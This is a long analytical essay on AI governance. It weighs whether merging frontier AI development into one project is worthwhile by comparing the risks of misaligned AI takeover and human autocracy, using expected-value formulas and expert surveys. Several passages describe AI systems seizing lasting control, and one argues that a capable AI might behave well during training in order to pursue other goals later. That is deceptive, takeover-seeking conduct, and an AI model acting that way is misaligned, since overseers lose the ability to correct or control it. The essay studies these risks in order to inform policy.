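# Sensitivity analysis of the expected-value comparison between AI takeover and human autocracy

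## The three outcomes, the two options and the break-even formula

In debates about AI governance, centralization means merging frontier AI development (work on the most capable systems of the day) into one project instead of leaving it to competing projects. This might make AI systems less likely to escape human control and take power, but it might also make it more likely that a few people use obedient AI systems to rule everyone else. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how likely each danger is, how much centralization changes that likelihood, and how bad each would be compared with the other.

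The usual way to make such a choice is to compare expected values. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Here the comparison gives a short formula with five inputs, and nobody knows any of them with much confidence. A sensitivity analysis examines how the result changes as the inputs change, and which inputs can reverse it.

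### One project or several

Proposals for a single project have official as well as academic backers. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, records in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a US congressional commission has called for a "Manhattan Project" for AI. Its *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) weighs the case for a joint project between countries. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), also from Forethought, considers a narrower version in which Western development merges while China's continues separately. The formula applies to any of these, but the inputs will differ depending, for example, on whether the project still has a rival, as a merged Western project racing China would.

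The main reason to think centralization would lower the risk of AI takeover is that a sole developer would not face competition, which gives developers a reason to move fast and neglect safety. *Extreme power concentration*, an article from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, makes this argument. But a sole developer would also have stronger AI than anyone else, and no rival would have enough expertise to expose its abuses. Forethought's report on coups therefore rates the risk of a human seizure of power as significantly higher when only one frontier project exists.

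Opinion is split on whether centralization is good or bad overall. Forethought guessed in 2024 that it is probably bad, but stressed that it was very unsure. It conceded that the probability-weighted harm of AI takeover might outweigh that of concentrated power, but doubted that it does and said it had not modelled the question. The forum post *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* argues that the fewer people who control AGI at first, the better. Such disagreements are hard to settle in prose because two people can agree on every qualitative premise and still disagree about the magnitudes.

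### The three outcomes

The comparison sorts every long-run future into exactly one of three outcomes.

AI takeover means that misaligned AI systems, whose aims differ from what their developers intended, gain lasting control of the world against human wishes. Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, describes it as AI systems seizing power in a way that leads to human disempowerment. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* adds two conditions that help with borderline cases: no human group controls the AIs, and the AIs do not get their power through payment or trade on terms they mostly honor. The definition does not require human extinction, so people might survive an AI takeover but have no say in what followed.

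In human autocracy, one person or a small group gains lasting, unaccountable control of the world, with AI that obeys them. Today even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse, and Forethought argues that obedient AI able to replace them would remove this restraint. A coup in one country does not count as human autocracy here, but it could lead to it if that country were far enough ahead of the rest of the world in AI. The report says the new rulers might then stay in power indefinitely.

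The third outcome, "neither", covers every future without an AI takeover or a human autocracy. It includes both a well-governed democratic world and one where quarrelling states get by, so its value is an average over very different futures, not the value of everything going well.

Some scenarios start as one outcome and end as another, and they are classified by who ends up in control. For example, a general might seize a state with AI systems that only pretend to be loyal, and rule until the systems push the general aside. Forethought's report describes such a case, which counts as AI takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slower process in which AI replaces human labour and thought, and voters and consumers lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any abrupt seizure of power. If misaligned systems end up in lasting control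 against human wishes, that also counts as AI takeover, however long it took. If nobody ends up in control, the scenario counts as the third outcome, "neither", and lowers that outcome's average value.

### The five inputs

| Symbol | Input | Meaning | Base case |
|---|---|---|---|
| m | baseline probability of AI takeover | its chance if development is not centralized | 0.15 |
| c | baseline probability of human autocracy | its chance if development is not centralized | 0.10 |
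| a | effect size on AI takeover | the proportional cut in m that centralization causes | 0.2 |
| b | effect size on human autocracy | the proportional rise in c that centralization causes | 0.5 |
| r | badness ratio | value lost through human autocracy divided by value lost through AI takeover | 0.5 |

The figures in the last column are illustrative starting values and nobody's estimate.

Both effect sizes are proportions of a risk, not percentage points. With a = 0.2, centralization removes a fifth of the chance of AI takeover, which is 3 percentage points if that chance was 15% and 0.2 percentage points if it was 1%.

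Both losses in the badness ratio, r, are measured from the value of the neither outcome. A ratio of 0 would mean that human autocracy is exactly as good as the neither outcome, and a ratio of 1 that it is exactly as bad as AI takeover. The ratio can also exceed 1, as it does on the view Davidson (2025) leans towards in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*. It could be negative for someone who thinks that the world would do better under a small group of rulers than under the neither outcome.

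### Deriving the rule

Call the values of the three outcomes V(neither), V(AI) and V(human). Without centralization, their probabilities are 1 − m − c, m and c, so the expected value is

(1 − m − c)·V(neither) + m·V(AI) + c·V(human).

Collecting the terms in V(neither) turns this into

V(neither) − m·[V(neither) − V(AI)] − c·[V(neither) − V(human)].

The first term is the same whether or not development is centralized, so it cannot affect the choice. What remains is an expected loss. The unit is free, and the convenient one sets the loss from AI takeover, V(neither) − V(AI), to 1. The loss from human autocracy is then r, and the two options compare as follows:

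- expected loss without centralization: m + r·c
- expected loss with centralization: (1 − a)·m + r·(1 + b)·c

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the net benefit of centralization:

net benefit = a·m − r·b·c.

The term a·m is the AI takeover risk that centralization removes. The term r·b·c is the autocracy risk that it adds, scaled by how bad autocracy is. Centralization comes out ahead when the net benefit is positive, that is, when a·m exceeds r·b·c. Dividing by b·c gives the badness ratio at which the two options tie:

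break-even r = a·m / (b·c).

The break-even r is the number of percentage points by which centralization lowers the risk of AI takeover for each percentage point it adds to the risk of autocracy. On this model, people should prefer centralization if their own r is below the break-even value and several projects if it is above.

The rule in this form assumes that a and b are positive, and they may not be. Forethought thinks that merging Western projects could raise the risk of AI takeover, for instance by provoking China to speed up. If a is negative and b is positive, centralization increases both risks and is the worse option at any positive r. If a is positive and b is negative, it reduces both risks and is the better option at any positive r. If both are negative, centralization reduces the risk of autocracy but increases the risk of AI takeover, so it is the better option only when r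 is *above* the break-even value.

Government economists use the same method. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the UK finance ministry's guide to appraising public spending, defines a switching value as the value a key variable would have to reach for an option to stop being worth the money. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) works through an invented scheme with benefits of £3,540,000, an initial investment of £2,000,000 and other costs of £958,000. Setting the net value to zero and solving for the investment gives a switching value of £2,582,000, so the investment could overrun by £582,000 before the scheme stopped being worthwhile. For benefits that analysts cannot price, HM Treasury also recommends working out what the benefit would have to be worth and then explaining whether so high a value is likely. The same approach suits the badness ratio, because few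 people could defend a precise figure for it but many could defend a view on whether it lies above or below a stated number.

### The base case

Putting the illustrative values into the formula gives these figures.

| | Several projects | One project |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 15% | 12% |
| Human autocracy | 10% | 15% |
| Neither | 75% | 73% |
| Expected loss | 0.200 | 0.195 |

The benefit, a·m, is 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.030. The cost, r·b·c, is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.025. The net benefit is therefore 0.005, equivalent to cutting the chance of AI takeover by half a percentage point. The break-even badness ratio is 0.030 / 0.050 = 0.6.

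Centralization has the higher expected value here, even though it raises the combined probability of AI takeover and human autocracy from 25% to 27%. This is because it makes takeover less likely, and autocracy is assumed to be only half as bad (r = 0.5). If r were 0.7 and everything else stayed the same, the net benefit would be −0.005.

These starting values are deliberately close to the threshold so that the effect of a change is easy to see. They are not evidence that the real decision is close. Someone with firm views on the five inputs may get a result far from zero in either direction.

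### From five inputs to three quotients

The condition a·m > r·b·c can be rearranged as

(m/c) × (a/b) > r.

The comparison depends on only three quantities: how likely AI takeover is relative to human autocracy, how strongly centralization affects the first relative to the second, and the badness ratio, which is one loss divided by another. In the base case, m/c is 1.5 and a/b is 0.4. Their product is 0.6, which is again the break-even value.

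So the verdict can stay the same even when the levels are very uncertain. Suppose one person puts the baseline probabilities at 3% for AI takeover and 2% for human autocracy, and another puts both fifteen times higher, at 45% and 30%. With the other inputs as in the base case, the first finds a net benefit of 0.001 and the second 0.015, so both favour centralization. Similarly, effect sizes of a = 0.04 and b = 0.1 lead to the same verdict as a = 0.2 and b = 0.5.

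Doubt about whether very powerful AI will arrive is one example. If both dangers require such AI, and its probability is q, then q is a factor of both m and c and cancels in m/c. People who disagree widely about q can therefore still agree on which option is better.

Reducing the comparison to quotients helps when the same uncertainty affects both the numerator and the denominator. When they are uncertain for separate reasons, the quotient is more uncertain than either. For example, if m and c could each independently be three times higher or lower than the best guess, m/c could be off by a factor of nine. The quotients also give only the sign of the net benefit. Its size depends on the levels of the individual quantities, and matters to anyone deciding how much money or political effort to devote to the choice.

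### What a sensitivity analysis asks

A sensitivity analysis shows how a model's result depends on its inputs. It doesn't require committing to a forecast, such as a 15% chance of AI takeover, so it is useful when forecasts are poor.

*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of analysis that modellers often confuse. Uncertainty analysis measures how uncertain the result is, while sensitivity analysis identifies which inputs are responsible for that uncertainty. The paper notes that economists commonly use "sensitivity analysis" to mean uncertainty analysis, as a test of whether a conclusion is robust. For a choice between two options, it is most useful to combine elements of both and find which changes in the inputs, within the range a reasonable person might believe, would change the sign of the net benefit.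 An input that can change the net benefit a great deal but never its sign matters little to the decision.

Sensitivity analysis methods are either local or global. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) explains that a local method describes the model's behaviour around one chosen point, which here is the base case. A global method lets the inputs range over all their possible values and usually requires the analyst to state a probability distribution for them, which is difficult when so little is known about the inputs.

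An easy way to test sensitivity is to change one input at a time and hold the others fixed. Saltelli and colleagues regard this as perfunctory unless the model is linear, and the net benefit is not linear because it multiplies inputs together. Doubling either b or c alone raises the loss from centralization from 0.025 to 0.050. Doubling both raises it to 0.100, an increase of 0.075, whereas the two separate increases add up to only 0.050.

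### What the formula leaves out

A single value of r represents every possible autocracy, although they vary widely. 80,000 Hours describes some rulers who commit mass atrocities and others who leave everyone else politically powerless but materially better off than the richest people today. Using an average is legitimate provided that centralization does not change the mix of autocracies. It might, because a national project would put different people within reach of power than a group of companies would. If the average badness of autocracies were 0.5 with several projects but 0.55 with one, the expected loss under centralization in the base case would be 0.12 + 0.55 × 0.15 = 0.2025. This is more than the expected loss of 0.200 with several projects, so centralization would no longer be the better option.

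The model also ignores recovery from dictatorship. Human autocracy is lasting by definition, so a dictatorship that collapses after thirty years does not count as human autocracy, and r·c leaves out its damage. If centralization made temporary dictatorships more common, the formula would understate its harm. The omission may be small, though. 80,000 Hours argues that strikes and uprisings would lose their force once AI did the work and the fighting, and that a government run by AI could preserve a ruler's values after the ruler's death.

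The formula also leaves out timing. Both probabilities cover the whole future, though the effect of a merger probably depends on when it happens. Forethought considers the period between human-level AI and far more capable systems the crucial time to slow down. A project that merged early and used its lead to pause during that period might reduce m substantially, while one that merged after the dangerous systems existed might barely reduce it.

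The formula also leaves out other dangers. 80,000 Hours expects that concentrating power in one country would end the risk of great-power war and that exclusive access to dangerous capabilities would reduce the misuse of biological weapons, but it warns that the struggle to get there could make rivals more reckless. Forethought adds the theft of AI models, since a single project might have better security but also attract more attempts at theft. A fuller formula would include a term for these effects, which could be positive or negative. In the base case, a change of only half a percentage point in the chance of another catastrophe as bad as AI takeover would cancel the net benefit or double it.

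## How bad lasting human autocracy is compared with AI takeover

The base case sets the badness ratio, r, at 0.5, just below the break-even value of 0.6. Neither lasting human autocracy nor AI takeover has ever happened, so there is no direct data on r, and writers disagree even on whether it is above or below 1. They disagree partly about who or what would end up in charge, and partly about how good the future would be otherwise.

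### The case for a ratio above 1

Davidson first compares an average person with an average AI system, and expects the AI to come closer to human moral standards. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and people still gain from selfish behaviour during their lives. AI systems learn from text that contains plenty of human malice, but developers then train them with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that human raters approve of. However, this training rewards a system only for appearing kind and helpful. Developers can also monitor an AI system's behaviour, and even its thinking, far more closely than society can monitor a person.

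The comparison, though, has to be between the people and the AI systems that would take over the world, and such people are not average. Davidson expects them to show "dark triad" traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy). Forethought's report on coups lists as the most likely plotters leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials, most of whom have already won a competition for power.

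Davidson also thinks people are more likely than AI systems to be sadistic or vengeful. An AI system with strange goals might kill people in its way, but it would have no reason to torment them. In the forum discussion of Davidson's note, one commenter lists human motives for cruelty, including envy, religious dogma and the wish to preserve a hierarchy, and points out that causing suffering does not help achieve most other goals.

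Davidson's last argument is that an AI system able to seize the world would have to be extremely capable, so it would probably avoid disastrous mistakes that a human ruler might make, such as mishandling a threat from a rival power. He considers this very important, but concedes that a ruler who followed AI advice could do equally well.

Davidson also gives reasons to doubt his own view. Developers are running out of internet text, and future systems may learn mostly by completing tasks, such as software projects, that a program scores. This rewards drives like making constant progress and skipping anything the task does not require. An AI system with such drives might use the future for things that have little value to people. Davidson still expects some training in kindness to have an effect, so that these systems would waste large parts of the future but also create a lot of value. The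 amount of training in kindness will probably vary with a system's job, and be greater for counselling than for logistics. If he is right, r depends on which system takes over, and developers could change it by training their systems differently.

Davidson calls his work a rough research note and says he has limited confidence in its methods and conclusions. At least one commenter who read the same arguments thought, with significant uncertainty, that human takeover would be better in expectation.

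### The case for a ratio well below 1

Several commenters reject the premise that good behaviour in training is evidence of good values. They argue that a sufficiently capable system would behave well in training whatever its goals, so that it could pursue them later. If so, training cannot distinguish a kind system from one that is waiting to pursue other goals, and the niceness of current AI systems is weak evidence about how a future one would behave after taking over.

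An AI's underlying values might also be alien. Davidson doubts this, because he thinks the world divides naturally into concepts that people and AI systems both pick up. One commenter replies that neural networks trained by reinforcement learning often acquire goals quite different from the intended ones. In one known case of a network learning the wrong thing, an image system meant to identify tumours learned to identify rulers instead. Researchers could describe that error in human terms. The commenter expects such errors to become harder to describe as systems grow more complex, but admits to having no strong evidence.

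The comparison therefore depends heavily on how difficult alignment (getting an AI system to have the aims its developers intend) is. If it is easy, an AI system that takes over may have aims close to the intended ones and still care about people, but if it is hard, the system's goals could be almost anything. Another commenter notes that a policy mostly affects borderline cases, in which developers only just fail, so the average AI takeover is the wrong one to consider when deciding whether to prevent some of them. AI systems in borderline cases are more likely to have kept some human values. This makes the AI takeovers that centralization would prevent less bad than average, which raises r.

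Extinction is the main reason commenters give for putting r below 1. They argue that almost no competent person wants humanity to die out, whereas many possible AI goals would lead to extinction. An opponent replies that past conquerors spared people because they needed them, and that Hitler might have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have replaced anyone on Earth with something he liked better. One of the original commenters answers that most human desires beyond physical needs concern other people, whether to be loved or feared by them, and that AI substitutes would probably not satisfy those desires. The opponent expects AI companions to be just as satisfying, which would remove a ruler's selfish reason to keep people alive.

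Even a terrible autocracy might also leave some chance of recovery. Rulers can die or change their minds, and any people still alive could benefit. But another participant points out that a ruler would ask AI how to make their power permanent. A regime that gave way to a good future would also not count as human autocracy, so the chance of recovery can lower r only if the ruler keeps control and governs better.

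Under a lasting human autocracy, most of the universe might still turn out well and only the part near the ruler badly, because dictators want things from the people around them and seldom care what happens in other galaxies. However, a power-seeker might send self-replicating probes everywhere to gather resources. If obedient machines could reach distant places with almost no effort, a dictator's lack of interest in those places would not reliably protect them.

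Some participants describe the two outcomes as bad in different ways. A commenter on *A question I was thinking about the other evening* thinks AI would probably kill everyone, but if it did not, the future would probably be nice. The commenter thinks powerful humans would be less likely to kill everyone else but too comfortable with a harsh hierarchy. Two people who agree with the commenter could still choose different values of r, depending on how much worse they consider extinction than permanent subjection.

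### Whether secure power improves a ruler

In *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?* (2026), Seth Herd and a forum user called cousin_it debate what a ruler with obedient superintelligent AI would do. Herd argues that most people wish others more good than ill, and that power has corrupted people because they had to fight to get it and keep it. He says a ruler without rivals would have nothing to fear and could ask a loyal AI for the truth at any time. Herd expects such a ruler to behave better and gradually become a better person, because circumstances shape character. He puts the chance of a truly horrible ruler at 1% to 10% for the individuals most likely to gain control, but stresses that he is very unsure.

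Cousin_it draws the opposite lesson from history. King Leopold II of Belgium treated Belgians well while treating the Congolese horribly, which suggests that abuse depends more on the difference in power than on the ruler's character. A ruler with AI would not need to exploit anyone's labour, but also would not need anyone to exist, and could create new creatures to favour instead. Cousin_it also doubts that rulers would accept an honest adviser, because they have always preferred people who agree with them. A flattering AI would let a ruler's views drift towards self-importance.

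A commenter on Herd's longer post, *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, objects to the excuse that past rulers hurt people for gain rather than for fun. The commenter argues that ordinary evil is harming others for a small benefit, so these rulers were evil in the ordinary way. Herd replies that a ruler whose AI could produce anything would gain nothing by hurting people, and that slightly more empathy than sadism would be enough for a good future on average.

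Other replies question whether the ruler would improve, since moral progress often comes from discomfort and necessity, which absolute power removes. One commenter imagines a three-year-old who gets everything they ask for and faces only the challenges they request. Nobody would expect that child to grow into the best version of themselves. An adult ruler might eventually ask the AI for help becoming wiser, but might first ask to be changed in a way that makes them unlikely ever to ask for that help. Herd responds that his case does not depend on moral growth, because ordinary goodwill backed by enormous power would be enough.

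Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives some evidence on how much very rich people give away. Billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would earn roughly $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away around $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that income. The essay also compares how rulers would choose AI advisers with how politicians choose human ones. Politicians pick advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to carry it out rather than whether it is mistaken.

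Both sides can be right, because they apply different standards. One standard is whether the people alive today live well. For that, 6% of a vastly richer economy would be more than enough, and even a rather selfish ruler could provide it. The other is how all of the future's resources are used, which depends mostly on the remaining 94%. A person who judges by the first standard will have a lower r than one who judges by the second, even if they agree completely about the ruler.

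### The selection effect in numbers

Davidson argues that AI systems are nicer on average, but the ones that take over may not be. He thinks AI values are much harder to predict than human values, so a larger share of possible AI values may be very bad, and AIs with such values are more likely to take over.

Invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a score measures how good someone's values are, and human scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and a spread, or standard deviation, of 1. AI scores have a higher mean of 0.5 but a spread of 2. Everyone who scores below −1 would seize power if they could, and nobody else would. For a normal distribution with mean μ and spread σ, the average score below a cutoff t is

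μ − σ·φ(z)/Φ(z), where z = (t − μ)/σ.

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of the area under the curve to the left of z. For humans z is −1, which gives 0 − 0.242/0.159, or about −1.5. For AI systems z is −0.75, which gives 0.5 − 2 × 0.301/0.227, or about −2.2. The table also includes the result for an AI spread of 1.

| | Mean of all | Spread | Share below −1 | Mean of those below −1 |
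|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0 | 1 | 16% | −1.53 |
| AI, values hard to predict | 0.5 | 2 | 23% | −2.16 |
| AI, values as predictable as human ones | 0.5 | 1 | 7% | −1.44 |

With the wider spread, AI systems are better than people on average but worse given takeover. With a spread of 1, they are slightly better in both respects. The comparison given takeover reverses at an AI spread of about 1.13, so AI values need to be only a little less predictable than human values to cancel the advantage of a better average.

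The result depends just as much on the cutoff for humans. If only people scoring below −2 were unscrupulous enough to seize the world, their average score would be −2.37, worse than the average for the AI systems with the wider spread. Obedient AI might weaken this selection, since a coup carried out by machines could require more technical foresight and less desire to dominate people.

Davidson objects to this whole way of modelling takeover. A system with excellent goals could still seize power to pursue them, so the main restraints on it are corrigibility (willingness to accept human correction) and respect for law and other people's freedom. A takeover shows that training for corrigibility failed. Training for good values probably went worse than expected too, but not necessarily, because corrigibility may be difficult for separate reasons. Davidson concludes that a takeover is strong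 evidence about a system's corrigibility but only moderate evidence about its values.

The example can include this if a separate score for cooperativeness decides who takes over, with the same shares of humans and AI systems doing so as before. If ρ is the correlation between cooperativeness and good values, the average value score among those who take over is −1.53ρ for humans and 0.5 − 2.66ρ for AI systems with a spread of 2.

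| Correlation, ρ | Humans who take over | AI systems that take over |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.31 | −0.03 |
| 0.44 | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| 0.8 | −1.22 | −1.63 |
| 1 | −1.53 | −2.16 |

AI systems that take over have better values than humans who take over if the correlation is below about 0.44, and worse values if it is above. Nobody has measured this correlation for systems able to take over, and it may differ between humans and AI.

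These scores still don't translate directly into r. If every AI system below some point on the scale would leave the universe equally empty, a lower score does no further harm. A human ruler's score could matter more at the bottom of the scale, where rulers go from being indifferent to being cruel.

### The outcome that both losses are measured from

Two people can agree about the value of both bad outcomes and still have different badness ratios, because r also depends on how good the future would be with neither. In the notation used to derive the rule,

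r = [V(neither) − V(human)] / [V(neither) − V(AI)].

If autocracy is worth 0.4, AI takeover 0 and the neither outcome 1, then autocracy loses 0.6 and AI takeover loses 1, so r is 0.6. If the neither outcome is worth only 0.5, the losses are 0.1 and 0.5, and r is 0.2. The base case breaks even at an r of 0.6, so valuing the neither outcome at 0.5 instead of 1 turns a tie into a clear preference for centralization.

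The effect runs the other way for someone who thinks autocracy is the worse outcome.

| Value of the neither outcome | r if autocracy is worth 0.4 and AI takeover 0 | r if autocracy is worth 0 and AI takeover 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.67 |
| 0.75 | 0.47 | 2.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 5.00 |

A poor alternative therefore moves r further from 1, whether r was above or below 1 to begin with. The absolute gap between the two bad outcomes stays the same, but the loss from each shrinks, so the gap is larger relative to either loss.

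The philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill have tried to judge how good an ordinary future would be if we avoid early extinction, in a series of essays called "Better Futures". *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill 2025) measures the value of futures by gambles. A near-best future is more than twice as good as another future if a 50–50 gamble between the near-best future and early extinction is better than a guarantee of the other future. Extinction is at 0 on this scale, and the top is set by the best feasible future, which is at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

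Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most futures in which humanity survives would fall far short of 1, the value of a near-best future. Their example is a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people living on an unspoiled Earth and beyond. If a larger flourishing population is better, that world might have only a tiny fraction of the value of a settled galaxy. Its people might also treat digital minds badly or misunderstand what makes a life go well. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest treating the future's value as the product of many such factors, which makes a high total hard to reach. For example, a future that scored 0.8 on each of ten factors would have a value of only about 0.11.

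MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, puts the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 10% of the best feasible. *Convergence and Compromise* reports that he once put the figure below 1%, raised it to nearly 10% after hearing some of the essay's arguments, and settled on 5–10%. These averages include surviving futures under a dictator, so the value of the outcome with neither AI takeover nor human autocracy should be somewhat higher if dictators make things worse.

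A low figure like this makes r very sensitive to small chances of an excellent result. If the neither outcome is worth 0.08, AI takeover 0 and a typical autocracy 0.02, on a scale where the best feasible future is worth 1, then r is 0.75. If the ruler also has a 5% chance of working out what is truly valuable and achieving the best feasible future, the expected value of autocracy rises to 0.069 and r falls to 0.14. If that chance is above about 6%, r is negative, because autocracy is then better on average than the neither outcome. If the AI system has the 5% chance instead of the ruler, r rises from 0.75 to 2.

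Forethought found that a surprising number of early readers of *Convergence and Compromise* thought a dictator would have a good chance of bringing about a mostly great future. The essay argues against this optimism. If there is an objectively correct morality, it may strike most people as alien, and a ruler could learn what it requires without wanting to do it. If there isn't one, people who start from different values and reflect in different ways have little reason to reach the same conclusions. The argument also applies to AI systems, so it is a reason not to rely heavily on either of the two small chances in the example.

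Divided power has its own dangers, which would lower the value of the outcome with neither AI takeover nor human autocracy. One group could threaten to create things that another group abhors, in order to extort resources from it. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that if groups carried out such threats, the future could end up "worse than nothing". A single ruler of the world would have no human rivals to exchange threats with, which is a reason for a lower r regardless of how kind the ruler is.

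### How moral views change the ratio

For people who care most about human survival, r depends mostly on how likely extinction is under each outcome. AI takeover doesn't always mean extinction, and a ruler might kill nearly everyone, but r will be low if extinction is much more likely under AI takeover. One participant in the discussion of Davidson's note says that almost nothing short of extinction is as bad as extinction, apart from endless torture. By that standard, even a brutal autocracy would destroy only part of the value that AI takeover would.

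The ratio rises if AI successors could have lives that matter, because an AI takeover that replaced humanity with flourishing digital minds might preserve much of the future's value. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse contrasts "humanity forever" views with views that are more open to a change in values. On the more open views, such a future could contain something good. But even if AI systems could have moral worth, the ones that took over might have no experiences at all, or create nothing that did.

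Digital minds also affect the value of autocracy. Moorhouse and MacAskill raise the possibility that owning a being with moral status is wrong even if it enjoys its work. A human autocracy would depend on obedient AI, so on that view it would rest on a form of slavery. An outcome with neither AI takeover nor human autocracy might involve the same wrong, but people would be free to campaign against it.

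Pluralists value a future in which many groups can pursue different ideals, and both AI takeover and lasting human autocracy would end that. People who think a single moral view is correct also have a reason to want many groups to share power, because groups with different values can often make deals that give each most of what it wants. In Forethought's example, one group keeps the Milky Way for a common-sense utopia, while another, which wants as much happiness as possible, takes all the other galaxies. When only a few people hold power, it is less likely that anyone able to make such a deal holds the correct view.

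How much this adds to r depends on how well such deals would work. Suppose 10% of people hold the correct moral view, and a single ruler chosen at random would impose their own view on everyone. The ruler has a 10% chance of producing a future worth 1 and otherwise produces one worth 0, so autocracy has an expected value of 0.1. If power is spread out and deals allow the minority to secure half of the possible value, the neither outcome is worth 0.5. If AI takeover is worth 0, r is (0.5 − 0.1)/(0.5 − 0) = 0.8. If deals achieve nothing and the minority gets only the 10% of resources it owns, the neither outcome is also worth 0.1, and r is 0. Forethought expects deals to work poorly between groups that each want as many resources as possible for their own purposes.

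The table gives invented values that someone with each moral view might assign, with the neither outcome set to 1.

| What matters most | Human autocracy | AI takeover | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human survival | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| Many moral views with a share of power | 0.2 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Flourishing minds of any kind | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.17 |

In the base case, the first of these people would favour centralization and the other two would oppose it, even if all three agreed on how likely each danger is and how centralization would affect it.

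### An illustrative range

A reasonable range for testing the comparison is 0.1 to 1.5. The range reflects a judgment about which positions have serious arguments behind them, and is not a confidence interval.

The bottom of the range corresponds roughly to Herd's optimism. Suppose a ruler has a 95% chance of providing a future as good as the neither outcome, worth 1, and a 5% chance of providing a horrible one, worth −1. Autocracy is then worth 0.9 on average, and if AI takeover is worth 0, r is 0.1. Lower and even negative ratios are coherent, as the 6% example showed, but they need either more trust in an unchosen ruler or a bleaker view of AI takeover. The history of unaccountable power and the tendency for ruthless people to gain it both count against more trust.

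The top of the range reflects a version of Davidson's position. If AI systems that take over preserve 40% of the value of a future with neither AI takeover nor human autocracy, and a human ruler preserves 10%, the losses are 0.6 and 0.9 and r is 1.5. This requires both that efforts to give AI systems good values go fairly well and that the ruler is bad. A much higher average is hard to justify because AI systems might have alien goals, although some individual autocracies would be far worse.

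The range includes the base-case break-even value of 0.6, and there are respectable arguments for values above and below it. The range excludes the extreme case in which autocracy could be worse than an empty future, where r has no upper limit. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* criticizes Moorhouse and MacAskill's product of factors for leaving out futures of negative value.

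## How likely each outcome is before any change in policy

The base case assumes a 15% chance of AI takeover without centralization (m) and a 10% chance of human autocracy (c). No published estimate matches either quantity exactly. Surveys tend to cover only the next few years or a much wider class of disasters, and individual forecasters usually consider a single country. Because the result of the comparison depends on the ratio m/c, the most useful sources estimate both risks on the same scale.

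### A Delphi study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

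Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about. Eighty claimed expertise in power centralization and 125 in AI misalignment. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030. They did this twice, once assuming "business as usual", in which governments and organisations add no new AI-specific measures, and once assuming "pragmatic mitigations", in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

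| Average chance of catastrophic harm, 2025–2030 | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |

The 17% is inferred from Saeri and colleagues' report of a fall of 8 percentage points to 9%. The 95% interval for the 18.0%, from 12.1% to 24.8%, describes uncertainty about the panel's average. Individual experts' answers varied far more. If all 80 of those who claimed expertise answered, the interval implies a standard deviation of nearly 30 percentage points among their answers.

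In their comments on misalignment, some experts doubted that AI systems have goals of their own, while others thought a disaster was unlikely but could happen very fast. One expert called power centralization perhaps the most stubborn of the risks, because the organisations that develop AI are also the best placed to profit from it.

### Why the Delphi figures are not m and c

Harm counted as catastrophic if it reached a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or an intangible equivalent. A misaligned trading system that caused a $100 billion crash would qualify even if its owners switched it off the next day. Similarly, the definition of power centralization includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so the experts could predict a catastrophe of this kind without expecting anyone to seize power.

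The severity scale covers ten kinds of harm, and only the one for democratic norms comes close to describing human autocracy. The top level for democratic norms is "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". An authoritarian takeover that breaks a country's democratic institutions is one level lower, so a national coup might not count as catastrophic on this part of the scale. Saeri and colleagues doubt that the top levels are equally bad across the ten kinds of harm. They suggest authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

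The study's low threshold biases its figures upward as estimates of m and c, but its short horizon biases them downward. For example, an expert who expected AI to become capable of replacing armies in 2035 could put the risk of autocracy by 2030 near zero and still think the risk over the whole future is large.

Any correction for both problems is guesswork. Suppose a tenth of the catastrophes from power centralization by 2030 would be lasting world autocracies, a 1.8% chance, and the risk after 2030 is four times as large. Then c is about 9%. If instead the share is a twentieth and the later risk is only twice as large, c is 2.7%. Nothing in the study favours either set of assumptions.

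The panel may also have been unusually worried. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more concerned than their colleagues. Saeri and colleagues also cite research in which specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than did superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions). Forecasting tournaments produced probabilities of only 0.01–0.35% for a catastrophe by 2030, although one of them defined a catastrophe as at least 800 million deaths.

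The ratio of misalignment risk to concentrated-power risk is more informative than the level of either. It is about 0.94 under business as usual and 0.82 with mitigations, so the panel considered catastrophes from misalignment slightly less likely than those from concentrated power. The low threshold would not affect the ratio if it inflated both figures by the same proportion, but it may well have inflated them unequally, because the two definitions are broad in different ways.

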